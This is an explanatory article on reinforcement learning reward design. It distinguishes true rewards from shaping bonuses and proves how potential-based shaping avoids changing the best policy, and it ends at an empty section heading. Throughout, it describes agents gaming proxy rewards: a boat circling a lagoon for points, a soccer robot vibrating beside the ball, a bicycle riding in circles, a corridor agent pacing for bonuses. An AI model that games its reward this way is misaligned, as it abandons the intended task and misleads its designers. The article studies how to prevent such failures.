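# Separating true reward from shaping reward in reinforcement learning, and detecting when an agent optimises the proxy

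## What are a true reward and a shaping reward, and how can the second spoil the first?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to build strong Go and poker programs, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. Somebody has to decide what earns reward, and that decision determines what the program learns to do.

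Designers often build the reward from two parts. The *true reward* measures only what they want achieved. The *shaping reward* is a bonus for behaviour that they expect to lead there, and they add it because learning from the true reward alone can be very slow. The agent receives only the sum, and it can raise that sum by collecting bonuses while doing the task badly.

### Agents, rewards and returns

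The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, such as its cell in a grid or the position of the pieces on a board, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives its reward. This arrangement, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, is a Markov decision process. The agent learns by changing its *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

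Many tasks come in *episodes*, runs that end when the agent reaches a final state (a goal, a crash, a checkmate) or when time runs out. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a *trajectory*, written τ, and the *return* of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The environment or the policy is usually partly random, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *expected return*, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected return. Nobody can observe the expected return directly, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the mean return over a number of episodes is an unbiased estimate of it.

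The sum often includes a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further ahead by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and in an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), such an agent may stay where it is and never reach the object that would have given it a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that γ can also be understood as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. For episodic tasks, Knox and colleagues treat an undiscounted sum as the right statement of the problem, even though most practitioners discount because it helps their algorithms learn. The examples below use no discounting unless they mention it.

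### What makes a reward function aligned

A *reward function* is the rule that assigns rewards. It ranks all trajectories from best to worst by their return, and probability distributions over trajectories by their expected return. People have such rankings too, at least roughly. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Bradley Knox, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and probability distributions over outcomes, the same way the human stakeholder does.

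*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the reward function's side of this comparison. The reward function ranks trajectory A at least as high as trajectory B exactly when G(τ_A) ≥ G(τ_B), where G is the return. It ranks two gambles, η_A and η_B, in the same way by their expected returns.

A small example shows why the ranking of gambles matters. Suppose that a self-driving car can complete its trip, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. Anyone would agree with that order. A policy that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Knox counts this as misalignment, even though the reward function ranks the three outcomes correctly when each is certain.

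His simplest example of an aligned reward function is for a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time towards a marked goal. The purpose is to reach the goal in the shortest average time, and the reward is −1 for every step until the agent arrives. The return is therefore the negative of the time taken, so maximising the expected return minimises the mean time to the goal. This makes the return easy for a designer to interpret. A reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise is also easy to interpret, because its expected return is the probability of winning.

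Knox then replaces the gridworld reward with a seemingly equivalent one, +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return now counts steps towards the goal, and an agent that maximises this count has no reason to arrive, because arriving ends the rewards. A further variant gives 0 for steps towards the goal and −1 for the rest. This sends the agent straight to the goal, but Knox still calls it misaligned because it counts wrong moves when the purpose was to save time. It also fails if someone moves the goal or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead to it.

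Subtracting 1 from every reward in the +1 version gives the −1 version, and changes the best behaviour from never finishing to finishing at once. Knox notes that adding a constant to every reward is safe when all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. In a task that ends at a goal, trajectories vary in length, so the constant changes the value of staying in the episode.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses much the same idea of alignment, in which an aligned reward function reflects people's intended preferences over trajectories. It describes reward design as still largely work for experts, who commonly proceed by trial and error and still produce functions that agents exploit.

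### Why designers add a bonus

A reward is *sparse* when the agent rarely receives anything informative. Sparse rewards are easy to write but, as Muslimani and colleagues observe, less common in practice, because current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so if only the goal gives a reward and random behaviour almost never reaches it, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. The gridworld's −1 arrives at every step but has a similar weakness, because every action looks equally bad until the agent has stumbled on the goal.

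The problem is severe in driving. Much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, and a drive can last minutes or hours, so it is hard to tell which of the thousands of small steering and braking decisions deserve credit. Knox and colleagues think this difficulty is part of why people who work on self-driving cars find shaping so tempting.

The remedy came from animal training. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the term to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found that to train a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement in the lever's direction. In reinforcement learning the designer does this by addition. If R is the true reward and F the shaping reward, the agent learns from

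R′ = R + F

where R′ is the *training reward*. The sum of R over an episode is the *true return*, and the sum of R′ is the *shaped return*. (Some authors call R the base, environmental or task reward.) There is one difference from the rat that matters a good deal. An animal trainer, as Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the practice, gradually changes the rewards to guide the learner, and a person who is standing there can stop paying for approaches to the lever once the rat presses it. A line of code goes on paying unless someone has programmed it to stop.

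Knox and colleagues admit that the boundary between true reward and shaping reward blurs when nobody has written down the true objective, as in driving. Their rule of thumb for a true reward is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Fuel cost is an outcome that someone pays for, while staying in one's lane is usually a way to drive well. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

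If fuel cost and collisions both belong in the true reward, and the designer has weighted them correctly, an agent may give up a little on one to gain more on the other, and the total that people care about goes up. With a shaping term, the agent can give up real performance to collect more bonus, and the training reward still rises. The bonus may also speed up early learning, so the designer sees progress and doesn't notice that the best attainable result has dropped.

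### A corridor with a bonus

The failure can occur in a task as small as a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, cell 4, or after 100 steps. The true reward is −1 per step, so the true return is again minus the number of steps taken. To speed up learning, the designer adds a shaping reward of +3 for each step towards the goal. Steps away from the goal have a shaping reward of 0.

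| Behaviour | Steps | Steps towards the goal | True return | Total bonus | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 4 | 4 | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| Pace between cells 0 and 1 for 96 steps, then walk to the goal | 100 | 52 | −100 | 156 | 56 |
| Pace between cells 0 and 1 for all 100 steps | 100 | 50 | −100 | 150 | 50 |

Walking straight to the goal is the best possible behaviour under the true reward and pacing is the worst, but the training reward is highest for pacing and then finishing, which earns 56. No behaviour can earn more, because an agent in this corridor can take at most four more steps towards the goal than away from it, so at most 52 of its hundred steps can earn the bonus. The agent needs the step count in its state to time its exit that well. An agent that observes only its cell can still pace until time runs out, which earns far more training reward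 than the direct walk. The agent that paces and then finishes reaches the goal on its last permitted step, so a designer who only counted arrivals would see it succeed every time.

One step forward and one step back leave the agent where it was. The pair costs 2 in true reward and earns one bonus of 3, a net gain of 1, and 48 such cycles lift the shaped return from 8 to 56. For a bonus of size b, an agent that makes k cycles before it walks to the goal has a shaped return of

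(4b − 4) + k(b − 2)

and the sign of b − 2 settles the matter. Above 2, every extra cycle pays. At exactly 2 the agent gains and loses nothing by pacing. With a bonus of 1.5 the direct walk has a shaped return of 2 and the long pace one of −22, so the optimal policy is the one the designer wanted.

A large reward for reaching the goal does not necessarily stop the agent from cycling. Klassen's teaching slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use nearly the same numbers, −1 per step and +3 for progress, but make the goal worth 100. Each cycle again nets 1, so a hundred or so cycles outweigh the goal, and with no time limit the agent can keep cycling.

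Keeping the bonus small works in the corridor only because each wasted cycle lowers the true reward by 2. If ordinary steps carry no penalty, as in many sparse tasks, any positive bonus makes a cycle a net gain for the agent. Sparse tasks are also where designers most want to add a bonus.

A small reward in the wrong place can also do disproportionate damage. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a task with three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth some large number M. The agent must pass through the stepping stone to reach the goal, after which it returns to the waiting state and takes a long time to leave. It can also stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. Its performance is measured by average reward per step. Suppose the designer credits the stepping stone with M/20 because it leads to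 the goal. An agent that stays there collects M/20 at every step, while an agent that makes the full trip collects M once per round. If a round takes much more than twenty steps, staying on the stepping stone has the higher average. Under the true reward, it earns −1 at every step, the lowest possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about a designer who mixes into each state's reward some fraction of that state's value, meaning the future reward it leads to. However small the fraction, the policy that maximises the mixed reward is the worst one available if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this example. They expect similar problems wherever the states that matter are hard to revisit and the states that lead to them are easy to stay in, but they leave a general theorem to later work.

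### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

A bicycle experiment is a well-known earlier example of the same problem as the cycle in the corridor. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, the agent in their first experiments earned reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Roughly half of each circle heads towards the goal and earned reward, while the other half brought no penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had caused this. Parr's slides attribute the circling to a bonus for balancing, which isn't what the original passage describes.

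Harutyunyan and colleagues later reduced the problem to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned a positive reward and all other moves earned 0. They then added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and ran 50 trials of 100 episodes each, with a limit of 10,000 steps per episode. The agent with the bonus got worse at the task as training went on, because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus and went for the goal less and less. This happened even with a discount factor of 0.99. Another agent received the same advice through a variant of potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus designed to leave the best policies unchanged, and learned much faster than an agent with no bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that Behboudian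 and colleagues later proved that this variant does not always preserve the best policies.

The soccer robot example comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that introduced potential-based shaping. As Forbes and colleagues retell it, the robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. Parr adds that the robot never tried to score. The bonus was a reasonable hint, because possession helps a team to score. But the robot could touch the ball many times a second, far more often than it could score, so it could collect the bonus repeatedly, as in the corridor's two-step cycle.

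The boat in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is probably the most famous of these cases, and people often treat it as an example of shaping too. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on the game's score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, hitting them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

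*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, calls the points for targets a shaping reward. That describes fairly well what the targets do for a human player, who follows them around the course. But it does not fit OpenAI's own account, in which the game's score was the whole training reward rather than a bonus added to a reward for finishing the race. The bicycle's designers could have deleted their bonus and still had a task for the agent to learn, whereas OpenAI would have had no reward left without the score and would have had to write a true one, perhaps −1 for every second until the boat crossed the line.

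Still, the boat and the bicycle failed in the same way. A *proxy* is any reward or score that an agent optimises in place of the true reward, whether a designer added it as a hint or adopted it ready-made. *Proxy optimisation* occurs when the proxy's return rises while the true return stalls or falls. It is more commonly called reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Knox and colleagues object that both names unfairly imply that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed function. The agent that paces the corridor for 96 steps supports their objection, because it correctly solved the problem its designer gave it.

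## Why define the two rewards separately?

The designer of the corridor could have written the training reward as a single rule that gives +2 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The rewards would be the same as before, since −1 + 3 = +2, so an agent would learn the same pacing. But a colleague reading the rule could not tell that the designer wanted a short walk, or that the +2 included a +3 hint. According to Knox, most reinforcement learning problems in practice have one reward function with the shaping already mixed in. He recommends first writing an aligned reward function without shaping, then adding a separate, optional shaping function.

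### Stating the problem and helping to solve it

The true reward defines the problem. The shaping reward is part of one attempt to solve it, like the choice of learning algorithm, and a designer should be able to replace it without changing what counts as success. Knox and colleagues cite the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning to support their rule that a reward should measure outcomes. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the reinforcement learning textbook, would put knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of future reward, rather than into the reward itself. But one of the textbook's own agents receives a bonus for exploring, as Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

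Separate functions also help with debugging. If a trained car keeps crashing, either the algorithm has failed to maximise the reward, or it has succeeded and the reward was wrong. A failing algorithm needs more or better training, but better training on a flawed reward can make the driving worse. If the designer has only the mixed reward, its return can rise because the car is driving better or because it is collecting more bonuses. With the true reward in its own function, the designer can also calculate the true return from the same episodes.

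Separating the two rewards also lets the designer tune the shaping without changing the task. A large collision penalty can teach an agent that drives badly never to move, which is the right conclusion for such an agent. Knox and colleagues object to shrinking the penalty to fix this, because the penalty that works best for learning depends on the agent's current skill and would have to grow as the agent improves, whereas the task stays the same. They would set the true penalty to match the risk that people accept in real traffic, and use a separate shaping term to soften it early in training.

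### Two discount factors

The discount factor raises the same problem, because one number is often used for two purposes. Knox distinguishes a problem-side discount from an algorithmic one. The problem-side discount is part of the task. It defines the return used to compare policies and report results, so it helps determine which policies are optimal. The algorithmic discount is a setting of the learning algorithm. Lowering it makes learning more stable but widens the gap between the algorithm's objective and the task's. Knox says that the algorithmic discount should be no higher than the problem-side discount, and that papers using neural networks usually set it to 0.99 or less.

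He gives an example of how much can depend on the choice. An agent stands at a junction and can go round one of two loops, again and again. The left loop gives +1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and the right loop gives 0 and then +2. Over an endless run the discounted returns are

left: 1 / (1 − γ²)  right: 2γ / (1 − γ²)

so the right loop is better only when γ is above 0.5. A designer who lowered γ to 0.4 to steady the learning, and had no other record of the task, would have changed the correct answer.

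Self-driving systems often make ten decisions a second. At that rate, a reward loses 90 percent of its value in about 2 seconds if γ is 0.9, in 23 seconds if γ is 0.99 and in just under 4 minutes if γ is 0.999. With γ at 0.99, a collision one minute ahead has about 0.25 percent of its full weight. Discounting that heavily may be an acceptable approximation inside a learning algorithm, but it makes little sense in a definition of good driving. With separate reward functions, the designer can train with γ at 0.99 and still score whole trips without discounting.

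### Why a bonus is not just another term

Knox and colleagues argue that an agent can improve the total that people care about by trading one real cost against another, but lowers it by giving up real performance for a bonus. The table shows both trades in three driving styles, with invented costs per trip. The shaping reward is a penalty of 0.5 per lane change, and the first two styles involve ten lane changes.

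| Driving style | Fuel cost | Expected collision cost | True return | Shaping reward | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 5 | 2 | −7 | −5 | −12 |
| Gentle | 3 | 3 | −6 | −5 | −11 |
| Gentle, never changes lanes | 3 | 6 | −9 | 0 | −9 |

Going from brisk to gentle driving adds 1 to the collision penalty but saves 2 in fuel, so the true return improves. Refusing to change lanes then raises the shaped return by 2 but lowers the true return by 3, because the car no longer moves away from hazards. An agent trained on the shaped return would settle on this third style, which has the lowest true return.

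The argument for defining the two rewards separately depends on the true reward having the right weights. If the designer has given fuel too much weight, the true reward will favour bad trade-offs even when it has its own function.

### What driving researchers did

Knox and colleagues looked for this separation in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 clearly used shaping and 2 more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes, keep their distance or, in one case, always steer straight. One reward function, which Knox reproduces from Min and colleagues (2019), includes a reward for speed. It also gives +0.5 for overtaking another vehicle, −0.25 for changing lanes and −10 for a collision, so twenty overtakes offset one collision if speed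 and lane changes are ignored.

The survey examined ten of the papers closely, and eight of these used shaping. None of the eight explained which part of its reward was the true reward and which was shaping, or discussed whether the shaping left the best policies unchanged. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those, by Jaritz and colleagues, discussed a harmful effect. In their racing game, the car fell short of the best trajectories partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

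Three of the eight papers reported return. Most compared their policies on other measures, such as how often the car crashed, so readers could not tell whether poor results came from the learning or the reward. The three reported returns presumably included the shaping bonuses, since nobody had separated them from the true reward.

The sample is small and comes from one field, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use their judgement to identify shaping that a paper didn't mention. Their finding that none of the papers described a separation is less open to dispute.

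### Trial and error

Eight teams, not quite the same eight as before, told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All had written a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and then changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues have two main objections to this. First, they object on principle to adjusting a problem to suit a particular solution. Second, the reward function may *overfit*, meaning that it works only with the algorithm, settings and training time the designer happened to use. Any later comparison between algorithms would then favour the one used for tuning.

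They let a designer tune a shaping reward by trial and error, because shaping is part of the solution. They also let a designer change the true reward after watching an agent, but only if the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task should measure. A designer can't apply these rules to a single function that mixes the two rewards, because a change to its weights could be either kind of change.

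Booth and colleagues tested how much harm it does to design rewards by trial and error. They first surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest one by trial and error, and 15 said they had shaped it. Ten had started from a performance objective for the task and 15 from intuition about how the agent would learn (they could give several answers). Seven had caught their agent using a loophole in the reward function and changed the function to close it.

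#### One task and 5,196 reward functions

The experiments used a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Eating prevents hunger for one step, and after the agent drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 10 percent at each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true return is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to the return, but the agent must drink to keep eating.

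Every reward function in the experiment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true reward is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues chose the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, and were left with 5,196. They trained ten agents on each function and ranked the functions by the true reward the agents collected during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, repeated the process and compared the two rankings.

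The rankings of reward functions under different settings were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. It was 0.11 between two learning rates. A τ of 0.07 means that a random pair of reward functions is ranked in the same order under both settings only about 53 or 54 percent of the time. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written reward functions. τ was between −0.08 and 0.13 in five of the six comparisons and 0.25 in the sixth.

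Some of this scatter may be noise, because each score is an average of only ten runs. Booth and colleagues therefore retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times each. One reward function gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its average score was between about 87,000 and 102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, and between about 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99. The differences in the other extreme cases also persisted.

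The function that came first at 0.99 gives 0.5 when the agent is not hungry and −0.05 when it is, regardless of thirst. This is the true reward rescaled and shifted by a constant, and because every episode has the same length, it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. In the 1,000-run tests, it did at least as well as the functions that had come first at 0.8 and 0.5. The unaltered true reward was the best of the 107 functions for two of the four algorithms. But at a higher learning rate, a reward that distinguished between thirsty and not thirsty did clearly better, so the true reward isn't always the best one to train on, even in this small task.

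#### Thirty experts

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. 97 percent of them shaped their rewards, although any of the available algorithms could learn from the true reward alone.

The researchers tested whether each submitted reward encoded the task. For each placement of the food and water, they calculated the reward's optimal policy and checked whether an agent following it ate as often as one following the optimal policy for the true reward. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed with the two in opposite corners.

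One expert set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the numbers seem to rank the four conditions sensibly. If the food is nine steps away, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before getting thirsty again. If it gets thirsty first, it has to walk back at −1 per step. Of the experts, 83 percent chose rewards this way, by asking how good each condition was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

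The experts worked in a notebook that plotted the true return alongside the return from their own reward, so many of them submitted a faulty reward even though they could see both curves. But each training run used a single, randomly chosen layout, so a reward that failed only in the hard layouts could look fine on the graphs.

Booth and colleagues assessed overfitting in the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They counted an expert as overfitting if any function the expert had rejected beat the submitted one by a set margin on any of three standard algorithms. By this definition, 15 of the 22 (68 percent) overfitted. One expert rejected a function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. The definition is fairly easy to meet, since an expert with several rejected functions had several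 chances to meet it, and the margin was only four steps without hunger per episode. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, the figure was 11 of 24, or 46 percent.

The main limit of this evidence is that it comes from a single domain, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. They also had a true performance metric from the start, which many real projects lack. The 53 percent figure is harder to interpret because the ten experts whose agents performed best received a $10 bonus. This gave participants a reason to submit whatever trained a good agent, whether or not it described the task correctly.

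Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should define both the reward and the discount factor twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

### Reward as a setting to tune

There is a respectable case for doing what those experts did. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, the paper that introduced Hungry Thirsty, treat the agent's reward as something to search for. They begin with a *fitness function* F, which scores everything that happens in an agent's lifetime, and define the optimal reward function as

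r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r. Nothing requires r* to resemble F. In their version of the task, fitness is the number of steps without hunger in a lifetime of 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and many did better than any function that ignored thirst. All of those that did so penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, and performance fell off quickly on either side. Other functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the agent seldom ate.

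In a later experiment, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed an agent in a grid where a worm appears at the end of one of three corridors and, once eaten, reappears in another. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches the same cell, and it plans as if what it currently sees were all it needed to know. When they rewarded it only for eating, it ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward they found, which gave the most weight to actions the agent had not taken recently, it ate about 409.

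*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) attributes such gains to the agent's limitations. In one experiment, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A reward tuned to the agent helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. The advantage disappeared at a depth of eight, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

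These results are evidence against always having the agent learn from the true reward. They also give a reason to doubt Knox and colleagues' preference for shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because an agent that can't find or carry out the optimal policy may need a reward that makes some other policy optimal.

But this approach needs two functions as well. If the score were the return of r, a designer could raise it just by multiplying every reward by ten. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) criticises the standard practice of using one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide it, and replaces that function with a designer reward and an agent reward. In Sorg's example, a chess program's designer wants it to win but might also reward it for taking the opponent's queen. The designer would still judge that bonus by the number of wins. Singh, Lewis and colleagues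 separate the discount factor in the same way, and note that it does not affect how they calculate fitness.

Knox and Sorg therefore disagree about how freely a designer may change the reward the agent learns from, but they agree that the score should stay fixed while that reward changes. The experiments by Booth and colleagues suggest another reason to keep the score. A reward tuned to one agent may be a poor choice for the next, and the designer will need the score to find that out and retune the reward.

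Reward design methods that use language models to write reward functions still define the two separately. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) defines the best reward as the one whose trained agent scores highest on a separate fitness function, which a person may supply or the system may determine automatically. If the system determines it, someone still has to check that it measures what people want. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) also lists the reward function and the fitness function as separate parts of the problem.

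### When nobody has written down the true objective

The boundary between true reward and shaping reward is often unclear in driving, unlike in a gridworld. Singh, Lewis and colleagues go further and argue there is no sharp line between rewards for ends and rewards for means. In their account, even eating only predicts an animal's reproductive success.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) question whether a designer can write down a true reward at all. They treat any designed reward as an observation about what the designer wants. The designer makes it with particular training scenarios in mind, and it is unreliable in new ones. Their method infers the likely objectives behind the reward and then plans cautiously. The experts' rewards that worked only when the food and water were close together fit this description well.

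The first function may be wrong, as the objection says, but it is still worth writing. It records the designer's current view of success, which other people can then examine and dispute. Mixing in hints about behaviour would make the designer's aims harder to infer, for a colleague or for an algorithm like Hadfield-Menell's. The boundary is also clearer in practice than in theory, since Knox and colleagues were unsure about only 2 of the 19 papers they reviewed.

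Their proposal to use money as the unit of reward for driving suggests a way to sort many of the terms. A designer can ask whether anybody would pay for a change in the term if every other outcome stayed the same. Passengers might pay for smoother braking, but probably nobody would pay for a car to be ten centimetres nearer the centre of its lane. Distance from other vehicles is harder to classify, because it is an indicator of safety but a nervous passenger might also value it in itself. The designer can put such a term in a third function and calculate the true return with and without it. If both versions rank the trained policies in the same order, the designer can choose between those policies without deciding whether the term belongs in the true reward.

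## When can shaping be added without changing the best policy?

The corridor bonus fails because a step towards the goal earns 3 while the step back costs none of that bonus. Potential-based shaping takes the bonus away again when the agent retreats. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher in states that are closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

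F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in the return. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is simply the change in potential, so an agent that goes round a loop and comes back to where it started has gained nothing from it.

### The theorem in both directions

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding potential-based shaping to the true reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if the designer chooses Φ badly. This property is called *policy invariance*. They also proved that if an additive shaping reward F does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment in which adding F makes a worse policy optimal.

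A bonus that is not potential-based can still be safe in a particular environment. The corridor bonus of 1.5 was safe only because the designer could set it below the true reward the agent loses in each cycle. Ng, Harada and Russell allow for such cases with the condition "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses a different proof to reach a similar conclusion, that a designer who uses another form of bonus has to fit it to the environment's transition probabilities.

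### Why the bonuses cancel

The proof that potential-based shaping is safe needs only addition. In an episode of three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state disappears when it leaves, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

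This cancellation is called telescoping. The agent does not choose its first state, so −Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the other term approaches zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the term is zero if the last state has a potential of zero.

The same sum works from any point in an episode. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. From s onwards the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), so the action value under the training reward is

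Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

An optimal agent takes the action with the highest value. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action that is.

Klassen adds that the equation holds for any policy, not just the optimal one. A policy whose true return is 3 below the best possible therefore has a shaped return exactly 3 below the best possible shaped return. This matters because few trained agents are optimal.

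### The corridor repaired

In the five-cell corridor, let γ = 1 and let Φ be −3 times the distance to the goal, so cells 0 to 4 have potentials of −12, −9, −6, −3 and 0. A step towards the goal still earns a bonus of 3, but a step away now brings a penalty of 3. With the true reward of −1 per step added, the agent receives +2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back. A cycle of one step each way gives a total reward of −2, the same as under the true reward alone.

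Every episode that reaches the goal collects 0 − (−12) = 12 in bonuses, whatever route the agent takes.

| Behaviour | True return | Total bonus | Shaped return | Shaped return with final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | −4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Pace for 96 steps, then walk to the goal | −100 | 12 | −88 | −88 |
| Pace for all 100 steps | −100 | 0 | −100 | −88 |

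With the old bonus, pacing and then finishing scored 48 more than the direct walk. Now it scores 96 less, which equals the difference in true return. The bonus still guides the agent at every step, since a step forward gives 6 more reward than a step back.

The third behaviour needs the correction in the last column. It has the same true return as the second, but without the correction its shaped return is 12 lower because the episode ended in cell 0, where the potential is −12.

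### When an episode ends in the wrong place

The leftover term does no harm in the corridor, but it can change the best policy elsewhere. Grześ gives an example with two final states. Entering one earns a true reward of 0, and entering the other earns 100. Suppose that a designer has given the worthless state a potential of 1,000 and the valuable one a potential of 10. Leaving out the potential of the state before, which is the same in both cases, the agent compares

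1,000γ with 100 + 10γ

and prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Practically every discount factor in use is higher than that. In a continuing task the agent would have to give back the 1,000 on its next move, but here there is no next move.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. A state that is last in one episode can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. In the corridor, the agent that paces until time runs out makes its last move from cell 1 to cell 0. With the correction, that move has a shaping reward of 0 − (−9) = 9 instead of −3, which brings the total bonus to 12. Grześ had earlier proposed making the last shaping reward zero, but this does not work because a designer could have put the same mismatched potentials one step earlier.

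Grześ applies the correction at a time limit too, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, treat running out of time as an interruption and keep the ordinary potential. Their limit is 324 steps and their γ is 0.99, so the leftover term is at most about 4 percent of the largest potential. At γ = 1 the term would not shrink, so a designer who doesn't discount needs the correction if the time limit is a real part of the task.

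### How much such a bonus can help

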